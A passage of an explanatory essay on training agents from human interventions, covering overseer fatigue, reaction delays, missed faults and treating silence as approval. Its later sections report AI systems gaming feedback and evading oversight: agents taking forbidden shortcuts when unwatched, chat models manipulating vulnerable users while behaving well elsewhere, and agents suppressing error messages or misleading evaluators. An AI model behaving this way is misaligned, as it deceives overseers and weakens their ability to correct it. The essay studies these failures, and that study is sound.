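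That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, in which each tester saw a single dangerous command. Rarity probably accounts for some of the gap, but Yan's participants also judged everyday actions instead of shell commands and had practised on examples beforehand. Still, the comparison shows that one detection rate can't be used for all overseers. A rate measured in a test full of faults would greatly overestimate how often overseers catch the faults of an agent that seldom makes any.

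### Does the design of agents wear down their overseers?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame much of the overseer's weaknesses on how companies build agents. They argue that overseeing an agent gradually destroys the abilities that good oversight requires.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less ready for the rare moment when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think coding agents make this worse. The user must pursue her goal while judging a stream of plans, commands and results that arrives faster than she can read it. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code that passes its tests is correct. She also does less of the underlying work, so she gets worse at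 spotting mistakes in it.

Training can then make the problem worse. Tired overseers approve things quickly, especially if the agent's explanation reads well. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then find it even easier to approve without thinking, which makes the next round of training data worse. An agent could also learn which failures its overseers tend to miss. All of this can happen without any developer intending it, as long as training rewards approval and overseers sometimes approve bad behaviour.

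Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that people review less well as prompts pile up, at least within a session. The claim that overseers lose skills over months or years rests more on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of people using language models for tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop only as a possibility, but it is plausible because Cursor's Composer had already found ways to get reward from users' reactions without doing better work.

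One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, which means keeping track of a plan while it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to settle into good habits. The objection still has some force, because experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than novices, which looks like adaptation. But they may be adapting to the mistakes they see often, and the baggage-screening game suggests that they would still miss rare ones.

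Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but they don't think these would solve the problem, because a tired user won't read them closely and may trust the agent more just because it gives an explanation. They also argue that better-aligned agents would still need oversight. If developers align agents by training on people's preferences, they depend on the judgement of people whose judgement is declining.

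A more practical response is to ask people for fewer decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that nobody can approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Auto mode similarly leaves most actions to an automated check. If the remaining prompts were mostly about real dangers, the low-prevalence effect should also weaken.

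In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not produce more careful answers. One group of participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, and a larger share of them concerned actions the user hadn't requested. Yet this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval. The two groups' tasks differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the gap.

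Loosening the requirements for reliable agents also depends on knowing which agents are reliable, and a long record of approvals can't establish that. Uber's driver had travelled the route 73 times with the software in control, but she spent nearly a third of her last trip looking at her phone, so the lack of a correction during that time didn't mean she approved of the driving.

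## How does reaction delay label bad behaviour as acceptable?

Uber's driver was not watching the road, but attentive overseers also react late. Even if the engineer in the learning car watches constantly and catches every mistake, she needs time to notice that the car is drifting, judge that it won't correct itself, and move her hands or feet. If the car makes ten decisions a second and she takes 1.5 seconds to react, the software labels the 15 bad decisions before each takeover as acceptable.

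With two takeovers in her ten-minute drive, that makes 30 wrong labels out of 5,800, or about 0.5%. But those 30 may cover all the bad decisions the car made, in which case every mistake would be labelled acceptable even though 99.5% of the labels were correct. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because each new mistake would begin with its own run of wrong labels.

Silence therefore becomes stronger evidence of acceptable behaviour the longer it lasts. Suppose one manoeuvre in ten is bad, and the engineer eventually takes over during every bad one, half the time within 1.5 seconds and 90% of the time within three. When a manoeuvre has just begun, the chance that it is bad is still 10%. After 1.5 seconds of silence the chance is about 5%, and after three seconds about 1%. Software does not account for this delay if it labels each decision as soon as the car makes it, or if it approves the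 last three seconds of a drive, when the engineer may have been about to object.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated driving systems, with 4,556 participants in all. The studies measured the time from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times for 520 groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which the learning car would make 27 decisions.

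A safety driver most resembles the participants who had to monitor the road throughout. They reacted in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 for those who were free to do other things. But many participants got an alert, which a safety driver usually doesn't. In experiments that compared reactions with and without an alert, the alert made people 0.58 seconds faster on average.

Drivers also took longer to react when the situation was less urgent. The mean delay was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency, presumably because drivers had more time to respond. A mild fault can therefore lead to more wrong labels than a dangerous one. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 1.33 seconds slower if they were holding a device such as a phone. Delays also varied more in conditions where they were longer on average,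 so a single correction for delay works worst in those conditions.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, cautions that times on real roads can differ substantially from those in simulators.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. It can't give reaction times, because many of these drivers acted without an alert and the recordings don't mark when they should have started to react. Training software has the same problem, because the log records when the engineer took the wheel but not when the car began to go wrong.

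These recordings also show that the danger often gets worse after a takeover. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Labelling each moment by how dangerous it was would therefore attribute trouble that began under automation to the driver. This supports the option in EIL, the method that labels silent stretches as good enough, of also labelling the first moments of the overseer's driving as bad.

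### Reacting to a lack of progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people often intervene in response to something less specific than a single bad action. Software therefore cannot always find what prompted an intervention by subtracting the reaction delay. In the study, eight people familiar with operating robots remotely each oversaw a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, giving 24 training runs. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy and used its value estimates to score what the robot and the person did.

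The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover scored nearly the same as the ones people let pass, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. They tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress, when the estimated value of its situation had levelled off or fallen.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model of an overseer. Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s, which rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task. At time t, the model compares the current value with the value k steps earlier. The overseer intervenes

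- with probability α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ
- with probability β otherwise

where δ is the least progress that the overseer expects. Suppose k is 20 and the robot's gripper spends 20 steps hovering beside a can. No single step is much of a mistake, but after the twentieth the person loses patience and takes over. Her objection is to the whole stretch, but software that takes silence as approval records 19 acceptable steps and one bad one.

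Participants were told to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which partly explains this result. A safety driver told to prevent collisions may react more to individual actions.

When a person took over, their action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of cases, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. A takeover is therefore decent evidence that the robot had recently been doing badly, but weak evidence that its latest action was worse than the person's.

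This is a problem for much of the research described so far, which used simulated overseers that judge each action separately. RLIF's simulated overseers, for example, usually step in right after a bad action. The test therefore favours RLIF, because the step it penalises is usually the one at fault and the uncorrected steps before it were mostly acceptable.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well such an action-by-action rule predicts what people do on held-out data. When the rule predicted an intervention, it was right 11% of the time, compared with 8% for random guesses made as often as people really intervened. The progress model was right 17.5% of the time, so most of the interventions it predicted still didn't happen. It predicted 61% of the real interventions, compared with 45% for the action-by-action rule.

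The choice of simulated overseer can also change which training method looks best. Four people oversaw six methods on two tasks, and the researchers repeated the comparison with simulated overseers. The six methods ranked in the same order with the progress model as with real people. The action-by-action rule gave a different order, which favoured HG-DAgger, a method that copies people's corrections. With real people, RLIF learned neither task in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

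The test was small, with six methods and four people, and the researchers were promoting their own method, which ranked first. RLIF has worked with a real person on a real robot arm in the peg and cloth tasks, so it can cope with human timing in some settings. Still, results from simulated overseers who react to each action are a poor basis for predicting how a method will perform with people.

### What delay does to a learning agent

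Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of delay by making a simulated overseer press the emergency stop a fixed number of steps late. They compared RLIF with their own method, RIFT, which also penalises the agent for departing from an earlier, partly competent policy.

| Delay in steps | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
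| 12 | 44% | 99% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied so much between training runs that the differences between delays of 4 and 20 steps are probably noise, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. For the learning car, 32 steps would take 3.2 seconds, less than drivers took on average to react when a situation wasn't urgent.

RLIF can spread a penalty to earlier steps, which probably explains why it still sometimes worked with moderate delays. As the delay grows, the penalised step is less closely related to the original mistake, and the algorithm needs more examples to connect the two. RIFT depends less on making this connection because its earlier policy already contains information about how to do the task.

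RIFT's result doesn't show that delay is harmless in general. It depends on a useful earlier policy, and the simulated overseer's delay was always the same length. The overseer also never let a mistake pass without a stop. If the episode was about to end before the stop was due, the overseer stopped it on the final step. A real overseer may let a task finish if it is nearly over.

### Marking the steps before an intervention

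The simplest fix is to assume that the bad behaviour started a fixed number of steps before each intervention. EIL does this with a window of 15 decisions. That number came from the model car's planning, not its overseer's reaction time, so it may not suit other agents or other people.

The table shows the learning car's labels for three window lengths. It assumes that every decision made during the delay was bad and every earlier one was good.

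| Reaction delay | 5-step window | 15-step window | 30-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 2 bad steps labelled good | 8 good steps labelled bad | 23 good steps labelled bad |
| 1.5 seconds | 10 bad steps labelled good | No errors | 15 good steps labelled bad |
| 2.7 seconds | 22 bad steps labelled good | 12 bad steps labelled good | 3 good steps labelled bad |

No single window suits all three delays, and one overseer could easily show all three in an afternoon.

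If the window is too short, the software labels the start of each mistake as acceptable. The car would learn that drifting towards a parked van is fine until the van is very close. Correct labels can't easily outweigh these errors, because the car drifts towards vans mainly just before takeovers, and the software mislabels the start of the drift each time.

If the window is too long, the software labels some ordinary driving as bad. Thousands of similar decisions elsewhere in the log are labelled good, and these will often outweigh the errors. A slightly long window is therefore the safer choice in many cases, except for behaviour that nearly always comes before a takeover. While the car is still bad at junctions, a long window will label most of its approaches to them as bad, including the well-driven parts, and the car may learn to avoid junctions.

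A designer who doesn't trust either label can give the doubtful steps less weight. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, which does this for robots that keep learning while they work. It sorts its data into demonstrations, the robot's own actions, human interventions, and the steps just before interventions. The robot learns to copy all of it, but interventions count for more and the steps before them count for less. If each of the 15 steps before a takeover had a weight of 0.1, they would together count as much as 1.5 ordinary steps. A weight of zero would drop them.

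Down-weighting makes a long window less harmful, because the agent still learns something from good steps inside it. But although the agent learns to copy the steps before an intervention less, it doesn't learn that they were bad. As with HG-DAgger, it may learn to recover from trouble without learning to avoid it.

Some methods have the opposite problem: the steps before an intervention gain value. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a training method, Q-OIL, that gives the agent a bonus for actions a person takes during an intervention, so that it will explore similar ones. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would pass part of this bonus back to the mistakes that led the person to step in. In a small navigation test, the bonus spread to every place the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides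 the agent's choice of actions. The other includes only the task's reward, and the algorithm uses it to estimate the value of what follows an action, so the bonus doesn't spread to earlier steps.

### Spreading feedback over recent actions

Reaction times vary, so some methods treat the delay as a probability distribution. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an agent learning to find its way through a maze. A simulated person judged whether each move had brought the agent closer to the goal. The verdict came immediately with probability 0.3, one move late with probability 0.6 and two moves late with probability 0.1. An agent that assumed each verdict was about its latest move would therefore be wrong 70% of the time.

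Adding verdicts to the maze's own reward helped the agent learn faster when the verdicts came without delay. When they came late and the agent ignored the delay, it did only about as well as an agent with no feedback.

The alternative builds on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which the agent learns to predict a person's feedback and chooses the action it expects them to like best. A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a neural network and applies each verdict to several recent moves. If H(s, a) is the predicted feedback and f is the verdict, +1 or −1, training reduces

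Σ (H(s, a) − f)²

where the sum runs over the recent moves that the verdict might be about. A single "bad" will count against some innocent moves. Over many verdicts, a move that was merely nearby gets a mixture of good and bad, while the real culprit gets mostly bad.

Arakawa and colleagues combined these predictions with an ordinary estimate of the maze's reward, and gradually reduced the weight of the human feedback. Their agent treated delays of zero, one and two moves as equally likely. They weren't, but the agent still learned faster than the alternatives, so a rough estimate of the delay may be good enough. *Human / AI Interaction Loop Training* (Navidi, 2020) instead weights each recent action by the probability of the corresponding delay. With the maze's delay probabilities, the latest move would get a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.6 and the one before that 0.1.

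In these methods, the software starts from feedback that arrived at a known moment and works backwards. Silence doesn't arrive at a particular moment, so the software can only wait until an objection would probably have come. In the maze the wait is two moves, but for a driver it could be several seconds, and longer for mild faults.

### Applying the correction to what comes next

Another way to deal with delay is to let the overseer react earlier. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the overseer where the agent is heading. In their driving simulator, a line of dots marks the car's predicted path over the next ten steps, or one second. If the dots run into an obstacle, the overseer can take over before the car reaches it.

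An early takeover creates a new difficulty, since the car never enters the dangerous states and so gets no corrections there. The software fills them in. It assumes that the overseer would prefer her action, a⁺, to the agent's action, a⁻, in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. For each of these states, it adds the loss

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss is 0.69 if the policy considers both actions equally likely and falls to 0.58 if it considers the overseer's action ten times as likely. The agent also learns to copy what the overseer did after taking over.

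The choice of L involves the same trade-off as a window before the intervention. Suppose the engineer steers left to avoid the parked van. Steering left would probably still be right four steps further along the predicted path, but 20 steps further along it might be too late to help, or take the car into oncoming traffic. If L is too small, the software leaves out many of the risky states. Cai and colleagues express this as a limit on how much worse the agent can be than the human, which grows in proportion to

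√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the remaining training error. δ_pref measures how much the assumed corrections differ from what the person would do, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the training data differ from those the agent visits. A larger L tends to increase δ_pref and reduce δ_dist.

In simulated driving, the best value of L was 4, or 0.4 seconds. Success rates rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. For a robot arm placing a ring over a peg, the best value was 6, so designers would have to choose L separately for each task.

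With a real person overseeing the simulated car, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The next best method reached 46%. EIL, which learns from silence, reached only 1%, even though the person controlled the car for 6,900 steps. However, 10,000 steps is a short training run, and EIL did much better in its designers' own tests.

Predicting the path is also easier in a simulator. Cai and colleagues found that, over one second, a simple model that assumes all other traffic stands still worked almost as well as the simulator's own predictions. On a real road, the line of dots could look safe while another car was about to pull out. The engineer would then have to react to the road itself, with the usual delay.

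## What does an agent learn when some of its behaviour goes unwatched?

When the engineer takes over late, the log records the takeover, and the software can work backwards from it. When she misses a bad manoeuvre altogether, there is no takeover to work from, and the software stores the manoeuvre as good driving. What the car learns depends on how many faults she misses and, even more, on which ones.

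### How often uncorrected behaviour is bad

Let p be the share of the agent's behaviour that is bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The overseer misses a fraction 1 − d of the bad behaviour, so bad behaviour that draws no correction makes up p(1 − d) of the total. Acceptable behaviour that she leaves alone makes up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a piece of uncorrected behaviour is bad is therefore

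P(bad | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 5% of the car's decisions are bad and the engineer never intervenes without cause. If she catches 90% of the bad ones, about 0.5% of the decisions she leaves uncorrected are bad. If she catches only 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among people approving a coding agent's commands, about 4.35% are bad. Labelling 5,800 uncorrected decisions as acceptable would then produce about 250 wrong labels, compared with about 30 if she caught 90%.

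The table gives the chance that uncorrected behaviour was bad when there are no false alarms.

| Share of behaviour that is bad | Overseer catches 90% | Overseer catches 50% | Overseer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.87% |
| 5% | 0.52% | 2.6% | 4.35% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |

Labels are wrong less often when an inattentive overseer watches a good agent (0.87%) than when a careful overseer watches a poor one (2.4%).

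False alarms make silence even less informative. If the overseer who catches 13.6% of bad behaviour also stops 10% of acceptable behaviour, silence lowers the chance of bad behaviour in the 5% example only to 4.8%. If d and f are equal, silence leaves the chance unchanged, because she steps in equally often whether or not anything is wrong.

These are averages over a whole log, but an agent learns what to do in each kind of situation. If the car takes one corner too fast every time, p for that corner is 100%, and every silence there is wrong, however good the engineer's record is elsewhere.

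The effect of those silences depends on the training method. EIL labels silent stretches as good enough, so if she catches 40% of the fast corners, 100 passes produce 60 "good" labels and 40 "bad" ones for the same action. EIL's losses grow in proportion to each violation, so with a small margin between good and bad, the total loss is lowest when the score falls on the side with more labels. The car therefore learns that the speed is acceptable, but it would have learned that the speed is unacceptable if she had caught 60%.

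RLIF, which gives 0 for silence and −1 for an intervention, has no such tipping point. The fast corner averages −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for a slower pass where she never intervenes. An agent trained this way can learn from an overseer who misses most faults, as long as it tries the better action often enough to compare the two.

### When all faults are equally easy to miss

If the overseer misses the same share of every kind of fault, each expected penalty shrinks by the same factor. For example, if she sets each penalty equal to the harm done and detects 13.6% of faults, a fault with a harm of 1 carries an average penalty of 0.136, and one with a harm of 2 carries 0.272. The worse fault still has twice the expected penalty, so the ranking of faults by harm is unchanged.

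When some harm goes undetected, the expected penalty for it becomes too small relative to the agent's other rewards. Suppose cutting a corner saves time worth 0.3 and does harm worth 1. An agent facing certain detection loses 0.7 by doing it, but at a detection rate of 13.6% it gains 0.164 on average. In general, a shortcut with gain g and harm h increases the agent's expected reward once the detection rate d falls below g/h, which is 30% here. An agent whose only reward is avoiding interventions has no gain to weigh against the penalty, but most agents are also rewarded for speed or for finishing the task.

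In tests on the simulated lunar lander, Pronovost and colleagues gave the simulated overseer the same probability, m, of failing to stop each action bad enough to deserve an emergency stop. On average, this changes the penalty from −1 to −(1 − m). The table compares RLIF with RIFT, which also relies on an earlier policy.

| Stops missed at each step | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
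| 0% | 66% | 99% |
| 40% | 58% | 99% |
| 80% | 31% | 99% |
| 95% | 53% | 97% |
| 99% | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results varied by about 20 percentage points either way, so the dip at 80% and the recovery at 95% are probably noise, but the fall from 66% to 20% is larger than that variation. If the penalties were the agent's only reward, shrinking them all equally shouldn't change which policy is best. But RLIF's training also includes a bonus for varied behaviour, which counts for more as the penalties shrink. The agent also sees far fewer stops to learn from.

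RIFT's 95% is less reassuring than it looks for anyone with an inattentive overseer, because the simulated overseer got a fresh chance to intervene at each step. If a dangerous descent lasts 20 steps, such an overseer will stop it 99% of the time even if they miss 80% of steps, and 18% of the time if they miss 99%. But a person who looks down at a phone for two seconds misses all 20 steps.

In the same experiments, false alarms affected RIFT more than misses did. RIFT succeeded 92% of the time when the overseer wrongly stopped about 80% of flawless landings, and 61% of the time when it wrongly stopped 99% of them. A stop ends the attempt, so the agent never finds out what would have come next. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because misses were measured per step and false alarms per landing.

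Both tests gave every kind of fault the same chance of escaping, so neither covers an overseer with blind spots.

### When the worse fault is easier to miss

Suppose the learning car has two bad habits. It brakes harshly at junctions, which causes 1 unit of harm, and it passes too close to cyclists, which causes 2. The engineer can feel the jolts, so she catches 90% of the harsh braking. She notices a close pass only if she is looking the right way, so she catches 20% of them.

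| | Harm | Detection rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh braking | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Close pass | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

Training now penalises the close pass less than half as much as the harsh braking, although the close pass is twice as bad. If the car can avoid braking by squeezing past a cyclist, it will learn to do so. Under a rule like RLIF's, which gives −1 for every intervention whatever the harm, the gap would be wider, with a penalty of 0.9 for the braking and 0.2 for the close pass.

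More driving gives the car better estimates of 0.9 and 0.4, which makes it more certain of the wrong ranking. The ranking reverses whenever the detection rates differ by a larger factor than the harms do, and here those factors are 4.5 and 2.

It is probably normal for human overseers to miss some kinds of fault more often than others. Baggage screeners mostly miss the rarest items, drivers react more slowly to mild faults, and it is harder to tell what will happen from a permission prompt to run a script than from one to delete a folder. These gaps have little to do with how harmful a fault is, and a rare fault can easily be the most harmful.

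The simulated overseer that objected only to the lander's horizontal movement was an extreme case, because it never detected crashes into the ground.

### Unwatched behaviour as missing data

Selective monitoring almost inevitably produces uneven misses. Suppose a reviewer opens one recorded drive in twenty and catches 90% of the faults in it. If the software treats the nineteen unopened drives as approved, her detection rate over all twenty is 4.5%. If the software excludes them and she chose the drive she opened at random, the rate is 90% for the remaining data. The difference comes entirely from whether the software distinguishes drives she watched without objecting from drives she did not watch.

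Reviewers seldom pick drives at random, though. They review the ones that set off an alarm or that a passenger complained about, so the unreviewed drives differ from the reviewed ones in ways nobody recorded.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. One of its main examples is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Court records later show whether a released defendant came back, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. The judge may also have reacted to something that isn't in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court. Two defendants with identical files, one jailed and one released, may therefore pose quite different risks, and software that learns only from the released one will miss the difference.

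The researchers get around this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge's records contain outcomes for many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. Researchers can let the software "jail" some of the people the lenient judge released, until it is as strict as a harsher judge, and then compare the results. This works if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

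Treating silence as approval means recording behaviour as good whenever feedback is missing. A court statistician would make a similar mistake by recording every jailed defendant as someone who would have returned to court if released, but the statistician at least knows which outcomes are missing.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) builds the distinction into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In the monitored version, every action still earns a reward, but a *monitor*, such as a person who is sometimes away or a sensor that sometimes fails, determines whether the agent sees it. When the reward is hidden, the agent receives a "no reading" symbol, which is different from a reward of zero. The agent must maximise all the reward, including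 what it can't see. It may also be able to influence the monitor, for example by asking a person to watch, though this may carry a penalty.

The difference between "no reading" and zero matters most when zero is the best reward available, as in RLIF. Suppose the car drives with small flaws on the main road and averages −0.1 per minute while the engineer watches. On a back road, where she checks her messages, the same driving gets no readings. If the software records these as zeros, it will train the car to prefer the back road, because unsupervised driving gets the same reward as driving without mistakes.

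An agent may never see some rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent look for the policy that does best if those rewards take their worst possible values. Treating silence as approval does the opposite and assumes the best about whatever nobody saw. The worst-case approach is too cautious when most unwatched behaviour is harmless, since a car trained this way might refuse to use unwatched back roads.

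### An agent that can tell when it is alone

An agent can exploit its overseer's absence if it has some sign of when she is there, even if it can't influence her. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) included a test of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. In the "absent supervisor" puzzle, the agent can reach its goal by a long way round or by a shortcut that the designers never want it to take. The agent receives a punishment for taking the shortcut only if a supervisor is present, and the grid shows whether one is. Both of the standard learning algorithms the researchers tested learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

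The agents did what their rewards favoured, and with such an obvious signal, the test could hardly have ended differently. It illustrates how much depends on whether an agent can tell when it is being watched. Suppose a shortcut saves 4 points, the punishment for taking it is 30, and the supervisor is there half the time. An agent that can't tell when she is there faces an average punishment of 15 and always goes the long way. An agent that can tell takes the shortcut whenever she is gone, saving 4 points each time. The supervisor watches equally often in both cases. But with the signal, the agent no longer faces a 50% chance of detection every time. It faces 100% when she is there and 0% when she is gone, so misses are no longer spread evenly across the situations it can distinguish.

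Real overseers don't signal their presence by lighting up the edge of a grid, so an agent has to pick up other cues. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that language models can do this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained chat models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random handful of those conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

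### Code review that cannot keep pace

In software companies, what goes unwatched often depends on how much time reviewers have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

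The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The growth in volume and the fall in coverage together imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

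He and colleagues found little sign of damage to code quality. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. If human review had been catching many serious faults, these measures would probably have worsened, so this is evidence that less review did not cause a sudden drop in quality.

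The revert rate can't show that the unreviewed code was good. A revert is itself an intervention, and it happens only after somebody notices a fault. Code that leaks data once a month or makes the next change harder won't be reverted until someone notices the effects and traces them back to it. He and colleagues say that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. They add that a rising number of pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts. Reverts per developer are estimated to have risen to 1.4 times their former level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

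This matters for training because developers of coding agents use the same signs. Cursor, for instance, measures how often its Composer agent's edits stay in the code. At a company like this one, many edits would stay because no person had read them.

Human review fell fairly evenly across AI-written and other changes. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review, and drew about 9% more human comments. Late in the study, though, the company began letting AI reviewers approve some changes by themselves. From then on, what people no longer saw depended on what an AI reviewer approved, which could make misses uneven if the AI reviewer shares blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.

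This was one company, chosen partly because it was unusually keen on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a formal review by someone other than the author, and that share held steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, who appear to run many coding agents, fewer than 30% of pull requests got a review. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole reason. The people who produce the most code get the least scrutiny, and a model trained on the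 merged code would learn disproportionately from their work.

### Does training select for faults that nobody notices?

So far the detection rates have stayed fixed while the agent learned. But training changes the mix of faults, leaving those the overseer tends to miss.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 visible faults, which the overseer catches 90% of the time, and 100 hidden ones, which she catches 10% of the time. After each round, training removes every fault she caught and leaves the others.

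| Round | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Interventions | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 18 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 81 | 9 | 11% |

By the third round, interventions have fallen by 91% but faults by only 59%. The overseer is just as attentive, but her detection rate has dropped from 50% to 11% because few of the remaining faults are ones she is good at seeing. This happens even though no one designed the agent to hide anything. Real training is less tidy, since correcting one fault can also affect similar ones. An agent corrected for passing parked vans too closely may also give cyclists more room, which would reduce hidden faults along with visible ones.

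*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the agent can also affect how much the overseer sees. It studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and training rewards the kind they prefer. In the paper's example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the evaluator sees only what appears on the screen. The installation fails in two runs, but in one of them the agent has used a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees no error in that run and prefers it, so training rewards the agent for suppressing the error.

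They express this as a difference between two quantities. One is the true value of a run, G. The other is the value that the evaluator expects given what she observed, which is an average of G over all the runs she thinks could have looked like that. Training on her judgements maximises the second. Lang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if the resulting policy is worse than the best possible one, the agent must be doing at least one of two things:

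- *deceptive inflation*, which means making the evaluator overestimate its behaviour more than she otherwise would
- *overjustification*, which means giving up some real value to stop her underestimating it, for example by filling the screen with reassuring detail

The result assumes an evaluator who is rational and always attentive but can't see everything the agent does. It doesn't show how often this happens in real training, and there may be no problem when the evaluator can work out what she didn't see.

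*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Software that stood in for a person's judgement provided the reward. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

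Training the models lowered the evaluators' detection rate, d, even though their time and ability hadn't changed. A company therefore can't measure an overseer's d once and reuse it. The evaluators were also trying to find mistakes and gave explicit verdicts, so an overseer who merely lets things pass would presumably do worse. The models were small by today's standards and the time limits were strict, which probably made the evaluators easier to fool, though few people spend ten minutes checking one answer from a chat assistant.

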